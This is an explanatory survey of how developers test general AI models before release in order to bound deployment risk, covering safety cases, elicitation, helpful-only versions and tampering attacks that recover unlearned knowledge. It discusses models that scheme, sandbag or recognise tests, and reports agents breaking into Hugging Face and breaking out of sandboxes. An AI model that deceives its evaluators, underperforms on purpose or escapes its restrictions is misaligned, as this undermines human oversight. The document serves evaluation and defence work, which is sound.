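# Bounding the risks of deployed AI systems by testing the general model before release

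## What it means to bound deployment risk by testing the model

A general-purpose AI model has many possible uses, most of which its developer does not choose. Before releasing such a model, developers test whether it could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They use the results to infer how much harm its later uses could cause. If the inference is correct, the harm stays below a stated upper limit, or bound, however people use the model.

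Companies rely on such inferences to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. But they are drawing conclusions about years of use, by people the testers never meet, from a few weeks of testing. Whether those conclusions hold depends on what kind of limit the developer has in mind.

### One model, many deployments

People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Other companies can build a customer-service chatbot on GPT-5, or give it a command line and let it write software. Each of these is a deployment, which means the model in a particular use, with given users, tools, computing budget, safeguards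 and scale. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems, for the sake of legal certainty, in *Recital 97*, one of its explanatory clauses. According to the European Commission, the Act counts a model as general-purpose partly because it "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".

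Developers would understandably want one test of a model to cover every product built on it. A developer cannot inspect all the products that other firms build on its model, and often does not know they exist. But it has the weights, specialist staff and versions of the model that no customer sees. A furniture shop with a chatbot has no way to find out whether the underlying model could help with a nerve agent, and no obvious reason to check.

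Regulators also have far fewer providers to supervise than deployments. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its obligations. The main alternative is per-deployment assessment, in which each use gets its own risk assessment, but nobody could supervise every deployment with comparable care. The chapter's signatories accept that they should consider the model together with the software around it and the computing power available when people use it, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

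*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early and full statement of the case for testing the model. Many governance proposals at the time sorted AI by area of use, as the draft AI Act did with its list of "high-risk" applications. Shevlane and colleagues argued in response that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in domains that look low-risk. One of their examples is a coding assistant that can insert subtle bugs into code for someone to exploit later. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developer did not intend.

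Much of this became ordinary practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes capability evaluation as the dominant way to measure these risks, with company policies calling for further scrutiny and stronger safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold.

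The 2023 argument is strongest when a test finds a dangerous capability, because that finding is a warning about every deployment of the model, including mundane ones. A test that finds nothing doesn't show that every deployment is safe. Shevlane and colleagues called model evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they listed misplaced trust in its results among its limitations.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and elicitation

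A capability is something a model can do when it, or its user, tries. A model that could find a security hole in a program if asked has that capability, even if nobody ever asks.

Propensity is how a model tends to behave, and how often, in a given setting. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but lets gender or age influence its choices. The system could produce the best allocation but tends not to, and a skill test that left out gender and age would miss the problem.

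Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from causing harm: refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. A filter that blocks requests for working attack code doesn't reduce the model's ability to write it, so someone who gets around the filter can use that ability in full. The European Commission's code therefore calls for providers to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest protections, such as a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training.

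Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include writing prompts that break a task into steps, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Testers can also put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory or a procedure for working through a task. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would.

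The statement "the model scored 40%" is incomplete without the elicitation method used to get that score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim without this information is really a claim about a testing configuration. For safety, the relevant measure is the most that a given actor could get out of the model with the best method available to them. This may differ a good deal between a student with a chat window and a well-funded criminal group.

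### Two kinds of upper limit

"Bounding the risk" by testing can mean establishing a capability ceiling or a rate bound. A capability ceiling is a limit on what any deployment can do. A rate bound is a limit on how often a harm occurs in a stated distribution of uses, meaning a particular mix of users, requests and settings.

Some notation helps here; it is not standard and comes from none of the works cited. Let C(m,d) be the most that model m can achieve on a harmful task in deployment d. Let Ĉ(m) be the capability that testers measured, and δ the safety margin, the allowance for error and later gains. The ceiling holds if

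C(m,d) ≤ Ĉ(m) + δ for every deployment d.

For the rate, let N(d) be the number of uses in deployment d, p(m,d) the probability of harm per use, and s(d) the severity of the harm when it happens. Then

expected harm in d = N(d) × p(m,d) × s(d).

The ceiling is attractive because it would simplify the second formula. Suppose a certain harm requires a capability of at least T, and Ĉ(m) + δ is below T. Then the probability that the model brings about that harm is zero in every deployment, and nobody has to count the uses, guess who the users are or check that the filters work. This argument depends on the ceiling holding for every deployment. C(m,d) varies with tools and computing budget, but if the testers' configuration did at least as well as the best of the deployments, the ceiling covers the rest.

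However, a ceiling on a model's abilities only helps with harms that take skill. A model invents a citation or gets a drug dose wrong because it lacks ability, so a low ceiling doesn't rule out these errors. Shevlane and colleagues left harms from incompetence outside their scope, along with risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with larger social and economic forces. For errors from incompetence, the useful measure is how often they happen.

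A model's rate of harm can differ between testing and deployment because users may ask a different mix of questions. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 answers about drug doses and never on other topics. If 1 in 100 test questions concerns doses, the rate of harm in testing is 1 in 10,000. If a pharmacy chain then deploys the same model and 80 in 100 questions concern doses, the rate rises to 1 in 125. Over a million uses, that means 8,000 dangerous answers instead of the 100 expected from the test rate.

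In principle, the tested rate can be corrected for the deployment's mix of uses. If no kind of use is more than w times as common in the deployment as in the test, the deployment's rate is at most w times the tested rate (in the pharmacy example, w is 80). But this requires someone to know the deployment's mix of uses, and it requires the model to behave the same way on each kind of use as it did in the test. Deployers can change the model's behavior through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts to push a model's propensities up or down a scale.

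The worst rate over all deployments would be a true but useless bound, because somebody can always set up a deployment in which every request is for the harm.

There is a more hopeful view of propensities. Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, often model the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. Since θ belongs to the test-taker and b to the task, an estimate of θ can carry over to tasks outside the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend this to propensities, for which either too much or too little of a trait can spoil the result: a reckless investor and a paralysed one both do badly. Their curve therefore rises and falls again around an ideal band. They object to the usual practice of reporting one aggregate score for a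 tendency, partly because the score depends on the benchmark's mix of situations, and they found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back.

This is evidence that something steadier than a raw rate underlies the model's behavior. But the tests covered four mild traits, including a preference for red over blue and a taste for risk, and used deliberately easy multiple-choice questions. The results are far from establishing a limit on how often a model does something rare and destructive. Even a well-measured propensity can't be converted into a rate of harm without specifying which situations the model will encounter.

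### From a failed test to a ceiling

When a model succeeds at a test task, the result sets a lower limit on its capability. If testers get the model to break into a practice network, then it can break into that network, and anyone with the same resources could get it to do the same.

When a model fails to do something in a test, the result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that the result alone does not show which. They conclude that behavioural tests offer only a lower bound on a model's potential for harmful behaviour. Testers cannot try every possible input. The paper estimates that the older model GPT-2 has about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), compared with some 10^80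 particles in the observable universe.

None of this makes a ceiling impossible. Scientists infer absence from failed searches all the time, when they have reason to think the search would have found the thing. But the reasons have to come from somewhere, and for AI models the argument looks like this:

1. The testers elicited the model's capability at least as well as any user will.
2. The test tasks represent the harm, so that a model which fails them could not contribute to the harm either.
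3. The model performed honestly and did not hold back.
4. No later gain in capability will exceed the safety margin.

C: Therefore, no deployment can do more than Ĉ(m) + δ.

Developers make arguments of this form in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Each premise can be false even if the others are true.

The first premise is a comparison, so whether it holds depends on who the users are. The European Commission's code asks signatories to at least match both the elicitation skill of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios and the tools and scaffolds that the model will have in expected use. Matching the skill of amateurs is far easier than matching that of a state.

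For the second, the direction of the error matters. Testers usually cannot test the harm itself, so they use a proxy, a safe task that stands in for it. For the result to be a ceiling, the proxy must be no harder than causing the harm. A model that cannot breach a well-defended practice network may still be able to breach a neglected hospital server. More generally, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference, even when people present it as a direct measurement, because reading it as evidence of capability requires a theory of what being capable at the task means.

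Evaluators used to take it for granted that models perform honestly on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, formalises this worry. It proves that a model which can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and more, is able to answer as though it could draw only the evaluator's distinctions, and that nothing in its behaviour then reveals the difference. The proof concerns the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, and it doesn't show that any actual model behaves this way. But it supports the logical point that a safety case which argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model's cooperation.

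A model can improve after it is tested. Shevlane and colleagues gave GPT-3 as an example in 2023. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Shevlane and colleagues also expected that a model might one day use, as tools, other models that did not exist when it was tested.

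The safety margin, δ, can cover some of this. If developers can estimate how much performance might rise with better elicitation or new tools, they can use that estimate to set δ, and the five- to twenty-fold figure suggests that it should not be small. It is much less clear what margin would cover a model that holds back or a task that measures the wrong thing, because the measured capability then doesn't indicate how far off it is.

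## The argument that a model is unable to cause harm

Safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation, later adopted them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts of a safety case: an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million. The scope covers who can use the model and how much it may improve before the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

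Engineers can usually base much of the argument that a system is unable to cause harm on a design specification. But AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, so most of their evidence has to come from tests.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that it could not do so under restrictions such as monitoring. Developers can also argue that the system is trustworthy, or cite the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. The paper illustrates the difference between inability and control with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe from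 an infant wherever he is, but safe from an adult in jail only while the jail holds him.

Setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities across every deployment requires an argument that the model is unable to cause harm. This argument is supposed to hold even if somebody publishes the weights and removes every restriction.

### A cyber example, link by link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into smaller claims until evaluators can test them. The table follows one threat through the argument. The names of the premises do not come from the paper.

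| Link | In the example | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A technical person with no security training uses the model to attack critical infrastructure | Completeness: the list omits no easier route to serious harm |
| Steps | Find a flaw in the target's software, then exploit it | Necessity: the attack cannot succeed without these steps |
| Proxy tasks | Security exercises with hidden flaws | Validity: a model that fails the exercises would fail at the real steps |
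| Elicitation | Testers add tools, a scaffold and fine-tuning | Full effort: an attacker could not get more out of the model |
| Threshold | The score of a cybersecurity apprentice | Calibration: a score below this line means no dangerous help |
| Conclusion | No unacceptable risk from this threat | Stability: the model stays below the line while people use it |

A threat model here combines an attacker, a method and a target. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest, meaning those that take the least skill. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for models.

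Tests also can't fully establish the completeness premise. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks from novel ones, which by definition resemble nothing on the list. For novel attacks, they propose that the developer monitor use after release, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could occur before monitoring catches it and that a developer has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. If the weights have been published, nobody can recall them. So even this model inability case depends partly on what happens in deployment.

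Dividing the attack into steps makes testing easier, because evaluators can test a model on each step without attacking a real power station. If nobody can perform one of the necessary steps, the attack fails. But testing both steps, as the template does, makes sense because an attacker may be able to do one alone and need help only with the other.

The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a random string hidden in a target system. A computer can mark them. The tasks might include finding the file that contains a flaw, and then the flawed lines of code. Goemans and colleagues ask for tasks on which failure implies that the threat is of no concern. As evidence for this, they suggest showing that the exercises resemble the steps of a real attack, or strongly predict success at them. Such evidence falls short of an implication, because a model could fail exercises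 that are good predictors and still succeed at the real steps. Developers are also under commercial pressure to choose tasks that their model does badly on, which is one reason Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the choice.

Clymer and colleagues propose eliciting the model's capabilities by having people perform the proxy tasks and then fine-tuning the model on those demonstrations. If the model still fails the tasks, that is strong evidence that it cannot do them, at least with the strategies demonstrated. The testers also have to rule out sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

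To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well people do without the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that technical non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with a search engine and 25% with both a search engine and the model, while apprentices solve 35%. The model passes because it hasn't lifted non-experts to the level of apprentices, even though it has more than doubled their success rate. That increase could matter a great deal if many people attempt such attacks. Goemans and colleagues concede that the framework needs a better account of uplift, including attacks that become larger or more frequent. They also note that volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motivation.

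The final premise is that the model won't later become able to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest a safety margin, which developers can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the dangerous task and the hardest version the model can do. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, plus extra training with 10% of the original compute. The case expires once gains use up this allowance.

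With so many premises, a developer can be fairly confident in each one and still not very confident in the conclusion. Let S mean that all the premises are true. If S holds, this threat can't materialise, and so

P(harm) = P(not S) × P(harm | not S).

If each of the six premises is 95% likely and they are independent, then P(S) is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. That leaves a 26% chance that something is wrong with the argument. To meet an objective of 1 in 10 million per year, the chance of harm when the argument fails would have to be below about 1 in 2.6 million, and the inability argument provides no evidence about that. A flawed argument doesn't mean that a catastrophe will follow, but the developer would need other grounds for thinking that it won't. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think linking test results to such a number would suggest a rigour that nobody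 can yet achieve.

### The objection that tests give no upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they elicited all of them.

The main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a type of memory error that lets an attacker take over a program. When Project Naptime ran the same model with a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had relied on the original result would have needed a fourteenfold safety margin to cover even the first-attempt score.

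Barnett and Thiergart also worry about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might look safe, but it could learn what it lacks from a few good examples.

The objection that no test can prove the absence of a capability is correct, but it applies even to GPT-2, a model from 2019 that could barely keep a paragraph coherent. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few people would disagree, because its capabilities fall far short of what a catastrophe requires. The objection is stronger for models whose capabilities are closer to that level.

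It also matters whose use of the model the ceiling is supposed to cover. For misuse by people, the testers don't need to find the model's full potential. They need only do at least as well as any attacker:

Ĉ(m) ≥ E(m,a) for every attacker a with access to the model,

where Ĉ(m) is the capability that the testers measured and E(m,a) is the most that attacker a can get out of model m. If this holds, the measured capability is a ceiling on misuse, even if the model has abilities that nobody has discovered.

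Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a helpful-only version of the model and permission to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. With these, testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state's intelligence service, whose abilities are secret. Testers lose these advantages if somebody steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time missed important threats or elicited too little of what models could do.

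The Naptime result seems to show only that one set of testers fell far short of what others could do. That is a good reason to distrust any safety case that doesn't compare its testers with likely attackers, but it doesn't mean that testers can never outperform them.

This argument is harder to make for autonomous systems. A model that pursues its own goals belongs on the list of attackers, and it may be much better at using its abilities than the testers are at bringing them out. Fine-tuning helps the testers when people can demonstrate the task, which they can't do for a type of attack that no human has thought of.

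Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, try to rescue part of the argument. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They break down the risk as

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme).

A developer can claim inability in two ways. The model might lack the reasoning and the knowledge of its own situation that scheming requires. Or it might be able to scheme but be too weak to do serious damage, even if nobody tried to stop it.

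The claim that a model can't scheme is the more useful one, because such a model can't strategically hide its other abilities. But a model that can scheme might hide that ability too. This isn't much of a worry for a weak model that is far from having the necessary skills. For a strong model, the argument assumes part of what it is meant to show. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that the problem is fundamental is therefore well supported for the most capable autonomous systems, but it goes further than the evidence for weaker ones.

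### Weaknesses in a real inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for scheming for its Gemini 2.5 model. The case rested on two main claims. The first was that the model lacked the stealth of a top human, which it would need to do severe harm under oversight. The second was that it lacked basic situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it.

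In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse this case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that builds robots to work alongside people and wants a Gemini coding agent to write its software. They listed 18 defeaters, or reasons why RobotCorp's safety case might fail, and 11 of them target the inability branch taken from DeepMind's case.

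Perhaps the most damaging problem is that the two main claims, that the model lacks stealth and that it lacks situational awareness, both rest on proxy evaluation. Scheming is supposed to require both capabilities, so the model is safe if either claim is true, but a flaw in the method could make both false. If each set of tests had a 10% chance of missing the capability it measures and the errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of the time. But if a single flaw caused both errors, the chance would still be 10%.

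Barrett and colleagues also give a high severity to two other problems:

- A model with situational awareness could recognise the tests and adjust its behaviour.
- Scaffolds, tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked.

The remaining weaknesses are mostly moderate. "Basic situational awareness" has no precise definition, so evaluators could design the tests to reach the conclusion they want. The human scores are so noisy that the comparison between model and people reverses on two of the five tasks. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than real work, and the situational-awareness tests were narrow and had no protection against sandbagging. A more basic doubt is whether models should be compared with people at all, since an agent might use strategies that no human would, or succeed by trying one configuration after another without understanding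 any of them.

One of the study's authors led an earlier external review of the DeepMind case, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. That review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), points out that a model doesn't need the awareness to find passwords or work out its access rights if the deployment already provides them, for example through leaked credentials or overly broad permissions. It also notes that single-session tests miss awareness that builds up over many sessions.

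The list is limited evidence. It came from a twelve-week role-play by a team of four, and Barrett and colleagues say that an open defeater marks a need for more evidence or argument and doesn't prove that a case fails. Some of the problems are also specific to scheming. A safety case about human attackers doesn't need to measure a model's stealth, although noisy baselines and untested scaffolds would still be problems for it.

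RobotCorp's finding about scope applies more generally. DeepMind had made its claim for use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight. Barrett and colleagues considered this a control case presented as an inability case, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get the oversight. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. An argument that was sound for DeepMind's purposes would have left RobotCorp exposed to losses a hundred times larger than it could accept. The team built its case mainly on controls and planned to drop the inability branch.

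### Thresholds that models have reached

Until about 2025, developers mostly relied on low test scores as evidence that their models could not cause serious harm. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described companies as implicitly reasoning that a model that did badly on a biology quiz was unlikely to be able to help build a bioweapon. But the scores were rising fast. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that arguments that a model is unable to cause harm would fail within a year.

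In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The precaution has the same effect on the safety case as declaring the model dangerous. The developer carries the burden of proof, so it loses the inability argument once it can't rule out a capability.

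On August 18, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold, the higher of its two cybersecurity levels. Around the same time, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting its safety rules and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

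Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical. It can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, with no human involved. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. By contrast, the threat in the template was that a model might raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

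By late October, Terra, a cheap model that OpenAI released to paying ChatGPT users, had met the threshold too. OpenAI's example of work for Terra is reading invoices and typing the details into accounting software.

Anthropic uses separate levels for chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), the company judges that the model has reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It places the model below CB-2, the level at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic holds this judgment "with some uncertainty".

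Above a capability threshold, the case for release depends on safeguards. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while access to Claude Mythos is limited mainly to vetted users. Because both have the same underlying capability, testing it can't show why only one is fit for the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the company released version 5.2 of both in November, Fable's filters blocked exploit generation and most biology research. They also blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version's filters. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. If so, users get fewer false alarms, but the safety of the public version depends on that claim being true.

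OpenAI's approach is similar. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes combining alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, from training through deployment.

Clymer and colleagues give control arguments much the same structure as inability arguments. Developers have to show that no user or model can get past the restrictions, and testers have to be at least as good at evading them as attackers are. The weights also have to stay secure because a control argument, unlike an inability argument, doesn't cover a copy that runs elsewhere without the safeguards.

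### Where developers still claim inability

Clymer and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2024. They rated capability tests as strong evidence, available to developers straight away, but expected the approach to scale badly because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Barrett and colleagues now think inability arguments will likely no longer work for the most capable systems. They point to the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

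The argument can still work for weaker models with a wide safety margin, particularly when the potential attackers are amateurs. For their strongest models, developers claim more narrowly that the models cannot cause certain harms that are harder to cause.

One of these is covert action by the model itself. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists the possibility that it has underestimated these capabilities among the limitations. This claim is the first of eight in the company's case about misalignment, which no longer rests on inability alone. Others concern the models' alignment and the measures that would limit the damage.

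Another is the automation of AI research. In September Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and engineers in capability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision not to declare that the next version had reached the relevant threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. METR's estimate is for a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability.

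The clearest remaining claim concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not place Mythos 5.2 at CB-2 either, and thezvi agrees with that decision. In the company's tests, teams of specialists worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

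These results suggest that the model can't yet replace the rare experts. But thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can see that the model is improving but can't tell how much of the safety margin is left.

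## Searching for the model's highest capability

An inability argument about misuse works only if testers can elicit at least as much capability from a model as any attacker could. Developers try to ensure this with worst-case testing, in which they build and test the most dangerous version of the model that the strongest relevant attacker could build. If that version falls below the capability threshold, the versions weaker attackers could build should too, because a weaker attacker has no method that the strongest one lacks.

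*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing buildings to carry several times their expected load. Testers can stress-test a model in several ways, from rewriting a prompt to altering the model itself.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

The methods that need the fewest resources leave the model unchanged and alter what surrounds it. Project Naptime used these methods to raise scores on buffer overflows from 5% to 100%.

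In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how far an attacker could get with very little money. They gave an openly available coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, security challenges from a competition for high school students. With an ordinary scaffold, the model solved 58% of them on average at the first attempt. Eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, cost less than $36 and was enough to raise that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%.

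The most effective method was to let the model revise its own prompt. After each failed attempt, it read the record and added advice to the prompt for the next attempt. The method used no security expertise or stronger model, so an amateur could have done the same.

Part of the gain comes simply from trying again. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

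pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 79% chance in 30. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI used 12 attempts in its report on the models o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model could therefore have looked much more capable in one company's report than in the other's.

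Whether repeated attempts should count depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try as often as they like, and usually knows at once when an attempt has worked, but someone attacking a login page may be locked out after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing these situations separately, and counting only the first attempt when the attacker can't reset the target.

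They also recommend increasing the number of attempts, and the number of steps the model may take in each, until the score stops rising. This is a good minimum, but a score that has stopped rising under one method can still rise under another. In their experiments, revising the prompt worked better than repeating it.

### Versions that don't refuse

Testers learn little about a model's capability from prompts and tools if the model refuses to help. A refusal scores the same as a failure, although it shows only that a safeguard worked. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

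Testers therefore want a helpful-only version. But *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a helpful-only version may not exist unless the developer makes one specially. This version should be at least as capable as the released model on ordinary topics. If it is less capable, removing the refusals may also have removed some of the ability testers want to measure.

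Companies have been vague about what they tested. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta described one cybersecurity assessment as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. At the time, outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with their safeguards in place. This has changed in at least some cases. METR (2026) received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one it calls "railfree".

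A helpful-only version shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests, but not what it could learn to do with some additional training. This is why Bowen and colleagues describe such tests as approximating the worst case.

### Fine-tuning and tampering

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. It can remove refusals and improve the model at a particular task. Wei and colleagues trained their coding model on 33 of its own successful attempts. After five passes through these examples, the model did better on challenges it had not seen.

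After ten passes, the model was more likely to succeed at the first attempt on the challenges that had supplied the examples. But its attempts also became more alike, so it gained less from having many of them. Testers therefore can't assume that combining the best version of each method gives the highest score. They have to search among the combinations, and an attacker may find one they didn't try.

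Fine-tuning also depends on testers having good examples or being able to recognise a correct answer. With either, it can bring out abilities that a model withholds, and researchers have checked this on models they deliberately locked.

Che and colleagues tested a wider set of methods, which they call model tampering. An attacker with access to a model's internals can fine-tune it, delete some of its weights or alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. The researchers compared these attacks with prompt attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They first tried to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology with eight methods of unlearning, a type of training meant to remove knowledge. They then tried to recover that knowledge from 65 versions of the model, using five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

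The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods.

| Version | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

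A tester using only prompts would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had worked almost perfectly. Yet fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps recovered most of the lost knowledge. Tamper Attack Resistance held up much better, but it impaired the model's fluency. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes that attackers want a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. A model that can barely write is of little use to attackers or anyone else.

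These results matter even for models whose weights stay private. Nobody can try every prompt, so a search through prompts can't by itself establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If fine-tuning always brought out at least as much capability as the best prompt, a developer could fine-tune the model, measure it, and treat the result as a limit on what any prompt could achieve.

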